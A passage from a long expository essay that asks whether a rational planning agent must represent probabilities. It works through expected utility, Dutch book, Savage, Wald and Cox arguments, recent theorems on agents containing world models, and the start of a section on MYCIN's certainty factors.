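# Must a rational agent plan with probabilities, and can they be added after a system is designed?

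## The question and the ideas it needs

Planning under uncertainty means choosing what to do without knowing for sure what state the world is in or what one's actions will bring about. Philosophers and economists study it as decision theory, engineers as control theory or operations research, and computer scientists as a branch of artificial intelligence. All these fields commonly describe uncertainty with probabilities. Many working systems nevertheless plan with definite facts, such as that the door is open, the patient has an infection, or the bridge will hold. Their designers deal with uncertainty afterwards by attaching numbers to the facts, setting a threshold above which the system treats something as true, or having the system replan when a plan fails.

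Does correct planning require probabilities from the start? If designers add them later or leave them out, what does the system lose? The answers depend a good deal on what "require" means, and explaining that requires defining some terms.

### States, plans and expected utility

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, and an *action* is something an agent does to change the state. The simplest *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions. Under uncertainty, a plan is more often a *policy*, which is a rule for what to do in each situation the agent might reach.

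The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) uses the example of an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. It describes the robot's world with six features: where the robot is (five places), how tidy the lab is (five levels), whether there is mail in the box, whether the robot is carrying mail, whether the user has asked for coffee, and whether the robot is carrying coffee. That makes 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 possible states. These features make up the robot's *ontology*, the kinds of things, properties and states that its representation lets it distinguish. This ontology doesn't include locked doors, so the robot could not reason about one, whatever probabilities it assigned to the 400 states. In a *probabilistic ontology*, the basic statements assign probabilities to possible states, objects and relations instead of asserting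 facts.

The robot can be uncertain both about what its actions will do and about which state it is in. When it tries to move to the next room, it might succeed 90% of the time and stay where it is the other 10%. It also cannot tell from outside the mailroom whether there is mail, and its sensors sometimes miss the mail even inside, so it may not know which of the 400 states it is in. One way to represent this ignorance is to give every state a probability. The resulting distribution is the agent's *belief state*. According to the textbook part *State Uncertainty*, a common method is to infer the belief state from past actions and observations, then apply a policy that maps beliefs to actions.

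Probability here usually means degree of belief, or how confident the agent is that something is true. Frequencies can inform a degree of belief without determining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit. Even if she has comprehensive weather statistics for the region, she still has to judge how far they apply to the day of the climb.

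*Utility* is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calculates expected utility for a walker who thinks rain 60% likely. Being dry but encumbered by an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain and leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes and the chance of rain stay the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. The right choice therefore depends on how much better or worse the outcomes are, as well as on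 how they rank.

Decision theory differs here from older work on planning in AI. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) describes success for a goal-directed planner as satisfying the goal. Under uncertainty, an agent can seldom guarantee that. Maximising the probability of the goal is not always sensible either. *Planning with Uncertainty*, a textbook chapter, points out that an agent whose goal was to minimise its chance of injury in a car accident would never walk down a sidewalk, or even go to the ground floor of a building.

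### Three claims

The claim that a rational agent needs probabilities can mean any of three things, and people often use arguments for one to support the others.

The weakest claim is about *behaviour*: a rational agent must choose as if it had probabilities and utilities and were maximising expected utility. An observer could then find some set of probabilities and utilities that fits its choices, whatever goes on inside it. Another encyclopedia's entry, *Decision Theory*, treats expected utility as a standard for assessing the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself. On this account, the agent need not even have the concept of expected utility. Philosophers dispute even this weak claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise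 probabilities and aversion to risk.

A stronger claim, about *representation*, is that the agent must contain probabilities that help produce its choices. This does not follow from the claim about behaviour. For example, if the office robot has perfect sensors, an engineer can work out the best action for each of its 400 states, taking the 90% success rate into account, and store only the resulting table in the robot. The robot then looks up its state and takes the listed action. Its choices maximise expected utility, but it contains no probabilities.

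Philosophers disagree about whether the robot lacks anything as a result. In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott (2026) distinguishes constructivists from realists. Constructivists take preferences as fundamental and regard probabilities as a way of describing the pattern in them. Realists think that probabilities represent something psychologically real that helps cause the preferences. A constructivist can say that the robot has whatever probabilities its choices imply, so the claim about representation adds nothing to the claim about behaviour. For a realist, the claim about representation adds a great deal, and it could be false even if the claim about behaviour is true.

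A mathematical result narrows the gap somewhat. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent which performs close enough to the optimum on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to agents that randomise and to agents that observe only part of their environment. Suppose an action will be tried 100 times, and the agent can meet its goal either by reaching a certain state at most *k* times or by reaching it more than *k* times. Its first move commits it to one of these options. If the true probability of reaching the state is 0.9, an optimal agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is low and switch when *k* reaches about 90, so an experimenter can infer the probability from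 the point where it switches. The proof doesn't apply to the robot with the table, because that robot can do only one job and somebody would have to compute a new table if its preferences changed. So a general agent seems to need information about probabilities. But the proof shows only that an outsider can recover that information from the agent's choices, not that the agent plans by calculating with explicit probabilities.

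The claim about design is that probabilities must be built into the representation used for inference and planning, and that they will not function the same way if designers add them later to a system made for definite facts. Someone could accept that an agent needs internal probabilities but reject this claim because they think the probabilities can be added later.

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take roughly that view of systems in which large language models (programs that learn to predict text) call tools and consult one another. They grant that decision making in general needs no explicit belief state, since many learning methods improve an agent's behaviour from rewards without one. They would leave the language models as they are and add a separate control layer around them, which would keep probabilities about the task, update them as results come in, and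 choose the next step by expected utility. Their examples are untested sketches, and they acknowledge the opposing view that there is little evidence that simpler prompting methods do worse without such a layer, especially when tasks are short or stakes are low. Their position is still coherent, and it shows that the design claim needs its own argument.

### Three ways of adding probability later

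Designers who start from definite facts can attach numbers to the rules or facts. The rule "these symptoms indicate this infection" might carry a strength of, say, 0.7, and the program combines the strengths as it chains rules together. This works only if the 0.7 keeps the same meaning whatever other facts the program has been given or has inferred.

They can also keep the planner as it is and add replanning. The planner assumes that each action has one certain outcome, a simplification called determinization. The agent follows the plan, and if it reaches a state outside the plan, it plans again from there, so neither planning nor replanning requires probabilities.

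An engineer can also apply probabilistic methods to the outputs of a finished system. A classifier is badly *calibrated* if its stated probabilities don't match the observed frequencies, for example if it reports 95% confidence in cases where it is right 80% of the time. The engineer can fit a correction that changes the reported 95% to 80% without changing the classifier itself.

### The bridge and the detour

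For example, an agent might have to cross a river and believe that the bridge ahead is 90% likely to be sound. Crossing the bridge means a loss of 0 if it is sound and 100 if it is unsound, because an unsound bridge will collapse. A detour means a loss of 1.

An agent that plans on the most likely state assumes the bridge is sound and crosses. But the expected cost of crossing is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, against 1 for the detour, so the agent should take the detour. Its belief was reasonable, but it went wrong by ignoring the other 10% before looking at the costs. *Planning with Uncertainty* says that an agent that reasons with uncertainty must consider "not only what is most likely to happen but also what may happen".

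Let *q* be the chance that the bridge fails and *C* the cost of a collapse. Crossing has an expected cost of *qC* and the detour costs 1, so crossing is right only if *qC* < 1, or *q* < 1/*C*. The table holds the believed chance of failure at 10% and varies *C*.

| Cost of collapse (*C*) | Expected cost of crossing | Crossing is right if the risk is below (1/*C*) | Better choice at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
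| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | Cross |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | No difference |
| 100 | 10 | 1% | Detour |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1% | Detour |

If a collapse counts as a loss of 5, the agent may treat the bridge as sound once it is more than 80% sure, but if the loss is 100, it must be more than 99% sure. No single threshold for "treat this as true" can be right for both, and a system that records "the bridge is sound" as a fact at 90% has lost the probability that the more cautious plan needs. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had a fixed threshold of this general kind. It did not apply a rule unless the certainty of the rule's premises was more than 0.2.

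The arithmetic also shows that a threshold is harmless if a system will face only one decision and its designer knows the costs in advance. The designer can then calculate the threshold once and build it in. The system stores only "sound" or "not sound" and chooses exactly as an agent with probabilities would. Problems arise when the same fact matters to several plans with different costs, or when the costs change after the designer has set the threshold.

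An agent can also put a value on information. Suppose it could have the bridge inspected before deciding, and the inspection would show for certain whether the bridge is sound. With *C* at 100, its best choice without an inspection is the detour, for a loss of 1. With an inspection, it would cross 90% of the time with no loss and take the detour the other 10%, for an expected loss of 0.1. The inspection is therefore worth up to 0.9. This gain in expected utility from observing something before acting is called the *value of information*. With *C* at 5, the same inspection is worth only 0.4. An agent that has already entered "the bridge is sound" among its facts would give the inspection no value in either case, because it does not expect to learn anything.

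Whether replanning can make up for ignoring probabilities depends largely on whether mistakes are recoverable. It does not help the agent that assumes the most likely case and crosses, because after a collapse there may be no agent left to make a new plan. If an unsound bridge instead had a barrier halfway across, the agent would only have to walk back and take the detour, at a total cost of 3. The expected cost of trying the bridge would then be 0.3, so trying it would be the right choice, and an agent that ignored the probability and replanned at the barrier would lose nothing by doing so.

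Calibration can ensure that when an inspection program reports 90%, it is right about 90% of the time. But calibration doesn't help if the program passes only the word "sound" to the planner, because with a cost of 100 at stake, the planner's choice depends on whether the probability was 90% or 99.5%.

Theorems in decision theory bear on how far the claim about behaviour supports the claim about representation. The claim about design has to be judged by looking at actual systems. MYCIN attached strengths to separate rules, and comparing it with the belief networks that replaced this method tests whether such strengths can express how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Pollock raises the opposite difficulty in *The Need for an Epistemology*, that a planetary rover will not have a complete probability distribution to plan with. PR-OWL and the probabilistic logics are attempts to build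 probability into the description of the world, while FF-Replan tests how well a planner can do by ignoring probabilities and replanning. Feedback controllers show when acting on a single best estimate is enough. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 raises the question of what happens to uncertainty between perception and planning. Language-model agents raise the question of whether developers can calibrate confidence after training or have to train for it.

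## What the theorems require: behaviour or internal representation

Most theorems people cite in favour of probability start from an agent's choices. They place conditions on those choices, then prove that some set of probabilities fits any choices that meet the conditions. Cox's theorem instead starts from numerical beliefs, and a 2025 result starts from how well an agent performs at many tasks.

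### Dutch books

Suppose an agent will pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and also 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. Buying both costs 1.2, and exactly one will pay, so the agent loses 0.2 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s argued that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability because an agent whose beliefs break them is open to such losses.

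The argument treats an agent's degree of belief in a proposition as its price for a ticket that pays 1 if the proposition is true. It assumes that the agent will buy or sell at that price, and that if it accepts each of several bets separately, it will accept them together. Given these premises, a bookmaker can provably make a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, against any agent whose prices break the laws of probability. If the agent prices both weather tickets at 0.4, the bookmaker buys them from it for 0.8 and collects 1. If it instead prices "the train will be early" at 0.3, "the train will be on time" at 0.2, and "early or on time" at 0.6, the bookmaker sells it the last ticket and buys the other two. The payouts cancel, and the agent loses 0.1. It is also a theorem that if the prices obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.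 To conclude that a rational agent must have probabilities, one needs the further premise that exposure to a sure loss is a fault in the agent's beliefs.

A planning agent also has to change its beliefs as it observes things. David Lewis devised a version of the argument for this, which Paul Teller published in 1973. Suppose an agent prices a bet that pays 1 on "clouds in the morning" at 0.5, and one on "clouds in the morning and rain later" at 0.4. Its probability of rain given clouds is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, but it follows a rule that will set its price for rain at 0.6 once it sees clouds. A bookmaker who knows the rule sells the agent a ticket that pays 1 if there are clouds and rain, at a price of 0.4, and buys from it a ticket that pays 0.6 if there are clouds, at a price of 0.3. The agent is now down 0.1. If no clouds appear, neither ticket pays. If clouds appear, the agent owes 0.6 on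 the ticket it sold, but the bookmaker buys back the other ticket at the new price of 0.6. The agent loses 0.1 either way, and it can avoid a sure loss of this kind only if its rule sets the new price at 0.8.

One objection is that an agent can decline to bet. Ramsey answered that people bet all the time, since anyone who goes to the station is betting that the train will run. In that sense, the agent at the river bets on the bridge when it crosses. The premise that an agent buys and sells at the same price is easier to reject. An agent that buys either weather ticket at 0.4 or less and sells either at 0.6 or more will never suffer a Dutch book on them. Allowing this gap between buying and selling prices is one way to arrive at imprecise probabilities.

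### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage did not use betting prices in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals* (Shaffer, 2009) explains his set-up with Savage's example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be bad. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The condition of the egg is the *state*, what the cook ends up with is the *consequence*, and an *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

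Shaffer gives the bowl a utility of 6 if the egg is good and 1 if it is bad, the saucer 4 and 3, and throwing the egg away 2 and 5. If the cook thinks the egg is equally likely to be good or bad, all three acts have an expected utility of 3.5. The bowl is best at any higher probability of a good egg, and throwing the egg away is best at any lower one. So an observer who knew these utilities and saw a cook reach for the bowl could infer that the cook thought the egg was at least as likely to be good as bad.

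Savage showed how to infer the utilities as well, using seven postulates about preferences. The agent must rank all possible acts consistently, including acts nobody could perform. Its preference between two acts must not depend on states in which they have the same consequence, which Savage called the *sure-thing principle*. For example, if a large umbrella and a small one are equally good on dry days, the choice between them should depend only on what happens on wet days. The agent must also rank consequences the same way in every state, and its preference for betting on one event over another must not change with the size of the prize. It must prefer some consequences to others. Another postulate requires that the states can be divided so finely that changing an act's consequence on any one piece would not reverse a strict preference. The last extends the theory to acts with infinitely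 many consequences.

Savage first defines event A as more probable than event B for an agent if the agent would rather have a prize depend on A than on B. The postulates guarantee that these comparisons follow the ordering rules of probability, and because the states can be divided finely, the comparisons determine a numerical probability for each event. The agent's preferences among gambles with those probabilities then determine its utilities. Exactly one probability distribution, together with a utility scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary, therefore ranks the acts by expected utility in the same order as the agent does.

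Shaffer objects that the set-up takes causal knowledge for granted. A cook who didn't know how eggs behave could not say what would follow from breaking a good one, since logic alone doesn't rule out its turning to gold. The cook would need probabilities for claims of the form "if I did this in that state, this would result", and Shaffer argues that there is no satisfactory account of such probabilities. A defender of Savage can include the causal facts in the states, so that ignorance of the laws becomes ignorance about which state is actual. The theorem then still applies, but someone has to list the causal possibilities. For a designed system, that means making a decision about its ontology, which the theorem doesn't help with.

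Pollock (2003) points out in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* that classical decision theory evaluates actions one at a time, while planners apply it to whole plans. The two approaches can give different answers, because a good plan may include an action that would not be the best choice by itself. Savage's framework can treat a complete policy as a single act, but the agent then has to rank complete policies, and Savage acknowledged that nobody could choose a policy for their whole life at once.

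### Wald's theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald derived probabilities in another way in the 1940s. In his setting, an agent observes some data and then acts, and its loss depends on the action and an unknown state of the world. A *decision rule* assigns an action to each possible observation. A rule has an expected loss in each state, calculated from how likely each observation is in that state. One rule *dominates* another if its expected loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it.

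In the bridge example, suppose an inspector calls a sound bridge good 90% of the time and an unsound bridge good 20% of the time. As before, the loss is 100 for crossing an unsound bridge and 1 for taking the detour. If the agent doesn't randomise, it has four possible rules for responding to the report.

| Rule | Expected loss if sound | Expected loss if unsound | Best if the prior chance of an unsound bridge is |
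|---|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 0 | 100 | below about 0.13% |
| Cross only if the inspector says "good" | 0.1 | 20.8 | between about 0.13% and 4.3% |
| Always take the detour | 1 | 1 | above about 4.3% |
| Cross only if the inspector says "bad" | 0.9 | 80.2 | never |

Doing the opposite of what the inspector advises is inadmissible, because following the advice has a lower expected loss in both states. Each of the other rules is best for some prior probability. Wald's *complete class theorem* generalises this to problems with finitely many states, observations and actions. If the agent can randomise between rules, every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some prior distribution over the states. Conversely, any rule that minimises expected loss for a prior that gives every state positive probability is admissible.

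With two states, the proof can be drawn as a graph. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its expected losses in the two states. Randomising between rules fills in the space between the points, which gives a shape with no dents. Admissible rules lie on its lower-left edge, and through any point on that edge one can draw a straight line that doesn't cut into the shape. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two states, which are the prior probabilities once scaled to add up to 1.

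With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, usually that the set of states is compact and the losses are continuous. Without them, some admissible rules are only limits of rules that are best for a prior. For instance, estimating the mean of a bell curve by the sample average is admissible when loss is measured by squared error. This rule is the limit of the best rules for flatter and flatter priors, but it is not the best for any genuine prior.

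Wald's theorem also assumes much of the probability it uses. The inspector's error rates are probabilities, and a designer who doesn't have them cannot calculate the expected losses. The theorem supplies only the prior, and an observer who doesn't know the losses cannot determine it, because doubling the loss from a collapse while roughly halving its probability favours the same rule.

### Choosing as if

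The theorems rule out some patterns of choice but allow any mechanism that produces the permitted ones. An engineer could write "cross if the inspector says good, otherwise take the detour" as one line of code. The rule is admissible, so by Wald's theorem some prior justifies it, but the program contains no prior. An observer can attribute to the program any probability between about 0.13% and 4.3% that the bridge is unsound. Similarly, a stored ranking of acts can satisfy Savage's postulates, and a stored list of bets to accept and refuse can be immune to Dutch books, regardless of how the engineer arrived at them.

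The philosopher Lyle Zynda made a sharper version of this point in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000). Take an agent that satisfies the postulates, and so chooses as if it had probabilities *p* and maximised expected utility. Zynda shows that the same agent can be described as having different beliefs, *b* = 9*p* + 1, on a scale from 1 to 10, and using a different rule for choosing. Under this rule, the agent multiplies each utility by *b*, adds up the products, and subtracts the sum of the utilities. For the walker who thought rain 60% likely, *b* is 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for no rain. These add up to 11, but certainty on this scale is 10, so the beliefs don't obey the laws of probability. Taking the umbrella now scores 6.4 × 5 + 4.6 × 5 − 10 = 45, and leaving it scores 6.4 × 0 + 4.6 × 10 − 10 = 36. These are nine times the old expected utilities of 5 and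 4, so the walker makes the same choice. Preferences alone therefore cannot show whether the agent has *p* and maximises expected utility, or has *b* and follows the other rule.

Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011) that theorems like Savage's can neither define degrees of belief and utilities nor justify the rules that degrees of belief should be probabilities and that agents should maximise expected utility. Even if rationality requires an agent's preferences to fit some probabilities, it doesn't follow that those probabilities are the agent's beliefs, or that its actual beliefs should obey the laws of probability.

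The best reply comes from constructivists, who hold that an agent has no beliefs beyond those that make sense of its behaviour. *p* and *b* are then like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and people use *p* because it is simpler. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a similar view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. Dennett's view is reasonable and answers Zynda. But it implies that the one-line program already has beliefs about the bridge, so it gives a designer no reason to put probabilities into the program.

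A more practical reply is that tables become too large. The office robot's table of 400 actions is enough only if its sensors are perfect. If they aren't, the right action can depend on everything it has observed. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences after twenty steps. The LessWrong forum post *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* concedes that an infinite precomputed table could imitate an agent perfectly, but notes that real systems have limited memory. An agent therefore has to compress its history, and a belief state is one way to do this without losing anything relevant to the decision. This is a strong practical argument for some internal summary of the evidence, but it doesn't show that the summary has to be a probability distribution. In a small problem, the table may still be the better design.

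### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox asked in 1946 what rules a numerical measure of belief must follow, whether or not anyone acts on it. His theorem is therefore about representation from the start. In 1986, Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz, in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, introduced it to artificial intelligence researchers, to whom it was still obscure. They stated its assumptions as seven properties:

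- *Clarity*: propositions are precise enough that an all-knowing observer could tell whether they are true.
- *Scalar continuity*: a single real number represents a degree of belief, and it can vary continuously from certain falsehood to certain truth.
- *Completeness*: one can assign a degree of belief to every well-defined proposition.
- *Context dependency*: the belief in one proposition can depend on the belief in others.
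- *Hypothetical conditioning*: the belief in "Q and R" is a function of the belief in Q and the belief in R given that Q is true.
- *Complementarity*: the belief in "not Q" falls as the belief in Q rises, and depends only on it.
- *Consistency*: logically equivalent propositions get equal belief.

Let *F* be the function that combines two beliefs into the belief in a conjunction. Consistency requires the belief in "Q and R and S" to be the same whether one combines Q with R first or R with S first, so *F*(*F*(*x*, *y*), *z*) must equal *F*(*x*, *F*(*y*, *z*)). If this holds for all values, and *F* is continuous and increasing, then the beliefs can be rescaled so that *F* is multiplication. Complementarity then implies that, after a further rescaling, the beliefs in Q and "not Q" add up to 1. These two rules are the ordinary laws of probability, and Bayes' theorem follows from them.

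Cox's theorem allows numerical beliefs to be any increasing transformation of a probability. Zynda's scale from 1 to 10 is one such transformation, so it counts as probability in other units. The theorem does not apply to an agent with no numerical beliefs. It is therefore relevant to designers who have already decided to put numbers into a system, and specifies how those numbers must combine if the designers accept the seven properties.

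Horvitz and colleagues used Cox's theorem to identify which properties of probability its rivals in AI lacked. One kind of fuzzy logic assigns beliefs to vague propositions, such as that a ball drawn from an urn is large, which weakens the clarity requirement. They illustrated the problem with a doctor who tells a patient that cancer is "somewhat likely" and that patients "usually" survive the operation. Another kind treats degrees of truth as degrees of belief and gives a conjunction the lower of its two parts' beliefs. This violates hypothetical conditioning. For a fair coin, it assigns 0.5 to heads, 0.5 to tails, and therefore 0.5 to heads and tails on the same toss. Dempster–Shafer theory assigns each proposition two numbers, a belief and a plausibility. Horvitz and colleagues traced this to a rejection of completeness, because the theory allows for well-defined hypotheses to which nobody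 can assign a degree of belief.

Their method does not refute a rival formalism, because the formalism's defenders can reject the property in question, but it does require them to say which property they reject. Rejecting completeness is much easier to defend than believing that a coin might land both heads and tails on the same toss. Horvitz and colleagues also noted that Cox's theorem covers only how beliefs are combined, not how the propositions are chosen or the initial beliefs assigned. They considered choosing the propositions a particularly hard problem for AI.

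In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), Joseph Halpern constructed a measure of belief over twelve possible worlds that meets Cox's conditions but that no rescaling turns into a probability. Cox's proof needs the equation for *F* to hold for all values, or at least for values packed closely together. Twelve worlds give only finitely many propositions, and so only finitely many combinations of belief. *F* has to satisfy the equation only for those combinations, so the step to multiplication fails.

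One response is to add the missing assumption. Jeff Paris had already given a rigorous proof in 1994 that requires the values of belief to be dense, meaning that for any combination of values, there are propositions whose degrees of belief come as close to it as one likes. No finite set of worlds can satisfy this. Kevin Van Horn argued in 2003 that the assumption is still reasonable, because a theory of plausible reasoning should use the same rules for every problem, and the combinations that arise across all problems are dense even if those in one problem are not. Stefan Arnborg and Gunnar Sjödin replaced density with the requirement that one can always refine a model by adding new distinctions.

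These responses work for someone designing a general method of inference. They are less persuasive to someone building one diagnostic program with a fixed list of diseases that they don't intend to extend. Halpern's objection stands for that program, and its designer would need another argument for probability. The designer could use the Dutch book argument, which applies to finite sets of propositions, but that would bring back the premises about betting.

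### General agents and world models

Savage's theorem shows that some set of probabilities fits a consistent agent's choices, but those probabilities need not match the world. A perfectly consistent agent can be confident in a bridge that is about to collapse. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) examines what an agent must have learned if it is good at achieving goals. A version titled *General agents contain world models* gives the details of the result.

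The environment in the theorem has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent can get from any state to any other, it has at least two actions, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. A goal is to reach a certain state, immediately or eventually. Goals can form sequences, and the number of steps in a sequence is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also consist of two or more sequences, and the agent satisfies it by completing any one of them. The agent's policy takes the history so far and the goal, and returns an action.

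The theorem assumes that the agent is competent and makes no assumption about whether its preferences are consistent. Competence here means meeting a *regret bound*. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

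To recover the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, an experimenter uses the choice already described, between reaching the state at most *k* times and reaching it more than *k* times. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and an optimal agent switches when *k* reaches the median. An agent with some regret may switch a little early or late, and the regret bound limits how far off it can be. The error in the recovered probability is at most

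√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

With *P* at 0.9 and *n* at 100, the error is at most about 0.043 for an optimal agent and about 0.060 for one with a failure rate of 0.5. With *n* at 10,000, it is at most 0.013 even for a failure rate of 0.9. So an agent that often fails must still have learned a good deal about the world if it performs nearly this well on very long tasks.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If *P* is 0.001, the possible error at depth 100 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. If the penalty for a collapse is 500, the agent at the river should cross only when the chance of collapse is below 0.2%, so it should cross a bridge that fails 0.1% of the time but not one that fails 0.5% of the time. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent competent at depth 100 has learned to tell these two bridges apart.

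Cifuentes showed that simpler goals are enough. The experimenter can offer the agent a choice between a run of successes and a single failure. If the probability of success is 0.9, an optimal agent prefers a run of 21 successes (10.9% likely) to one failure (10%), but prefers the failure to a run of 22 (9.8%). This switch alone lets the experimenter place the probability of success between about 0.897 and 0.901. For agents that randomise, Cifuentes's proof requires a failure rate below one half. This is because an agent that tosses a coin to pick between two such goals always achieves at least half the best possible chance, yet the experimenter learns nothing from its choices.

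The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose such an agent must reach the tidy lab on its next move, and one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 30%. It only has to pick the better action, so it would make the same choice if the probabilities were 50% and 40%, or 2% and 1%. The paper proves that the choices of an optimal agent of this kind give no useful bound on the transition probabilities. With longer goals, the agent has to compare the chance of many successes with the chance of few, and knowing which action is better is no longer enough.

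The same weakness affects an older result, the *good regulator theorem* of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which people often cite as showing that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls. *General agents contain world models* points out that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimises the disorder of its environment must respond deterministically. Conant and Ashby interpret this response as a model, but by that standard a controller that takes the same action in every state would also have a model.

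### Whether the agent uses the model

The 2025 theorem proves only that an outsider can work out a model from the agent's choices. The paper acknowledges that this leaves open how the agent uses the model and what the agent knows. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt on causal models, which leaves open how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally. It also notes that the experimenter must know the agent's goals to work out the model, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of a model and a goal. The claim is harder to assess because researchers use the term "world model" for different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models, video generators and learned simulators among them.

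Cifuentes extends the result to agents that cannot fully observe the world, but gives a reason for caution. After the first move, the agent can achieve the test goals by moving at random, since the environment will eventually return it to the right state. Only the first choice takes skill, and it requires knowing one probability and doing some arithmetic. The agent may even achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The result also depends on defining the goals by the real states and giving the agent unlimited time. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know the transition probabilities at all.

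Other work questions how often real agents meet the theorem's conditions. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent that is optimal for a single reward instead of many goals. Its policy carries only part of the information about the environment, as one would expect from the office robot with a table. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent fails the regret bound on some goals, one can construct a false model of the environment that fits its behaviour as well as the true one. The paper says that general agents tend to be close to optimal only at particular bottlenecks, so it certifies their models one transition at a time.

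*General agents contain world models* also reports experiments in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The probabilities recovered from them were still accurate on average, and more so for agents that could handle longer goals. This is consistent with *World Models in Pieces*, because the average error can be low even when the error for one transition is large. For an agent facing a bridge that may collapse, that transition could be the only one that matters.

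*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracts models of the environment from agents that were not explicitly trained to learn them. It uses the agents' internal estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. From the estimates of an agent trained on only four goals, the method recovered a model of how a simulated robot arm moves. A new policy trained in that model was close to optimal on goals the original agent had never seen. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward tended to yield more accurate models (rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error). This is good evidence that capable agents store usable information about their environment, even if nobody designed them to. But an outside algorithm extracted the model and did the new planning, so the experiment doesn't show that the original agent could have used the model to plan.

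Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closest to proving a claim about internal representation. He notes that earlier results showed belief states are sufficient for optimal control, but not that they are necessary. His proof turns prediction into a choice between two bets, one on an event and one against it. An agent that performs well must usually choose the better bet when one outcome is much more likely, but it can often choose the worse one when the odds are nearly even. If the event has a probability of 0.9, and the agent's chance of winning is within 5% of the best possible, it must choose the better bet at least 94% of the time. If the probability is 0.55, the same 5% margin allows it to choose the worse bet more than a quarter of the time.

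Nayebi applies this to memory. Suppose the office robot sometimes hears the mail cart go past. If it has heard the cart, there is a 90% chance of mail in the box, and otherwise a 10% chance. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it will bet the same way in both, or randomise in the same way. Its probabilities of betting wrongly in the two cases add up to 1, and if the cases are equally common, its average chance of winning is about 44% below the best possible. Unlike Savage's theorem, this result constrains what is inside the agent, because a robot that does better must have something in its memory that distinguishes the two cases.

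The robot could meet the constraint with a single bit that records whether it has heard the cart, and the bit is not a probability. The tasks determine which distinctions the agent needs, and Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can require an agent to make a distinction that its goals never test. At the river, an agent that only faces a collapse cost of 100 needs to remember whether the risk is above or below 1%. If it also faces other costs, it must remember whether the risk is above or below the threshold for each of them. A designer can store these categories instead of a probability, but a new cost may need a threshold that falls inside one of them. An agent that stored the probability could handle the new cost without changing its memory.

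## MYCIN: certainty factors attached to rules

MYCIN's designers took a type of rule they had used for definite facts and attached numbers to it. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, who worked on the program at Stanford University, described its task as selecting antibiotics for bacteremia, an infection of the blood. The group later extended it to meningitis. A doctor who suspects either disease often has to start treatment before the laboratory identifies the organism, so MYCIN had to recommend drugs as well as make a diagnosis.

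### The rules and the first attempt with probability

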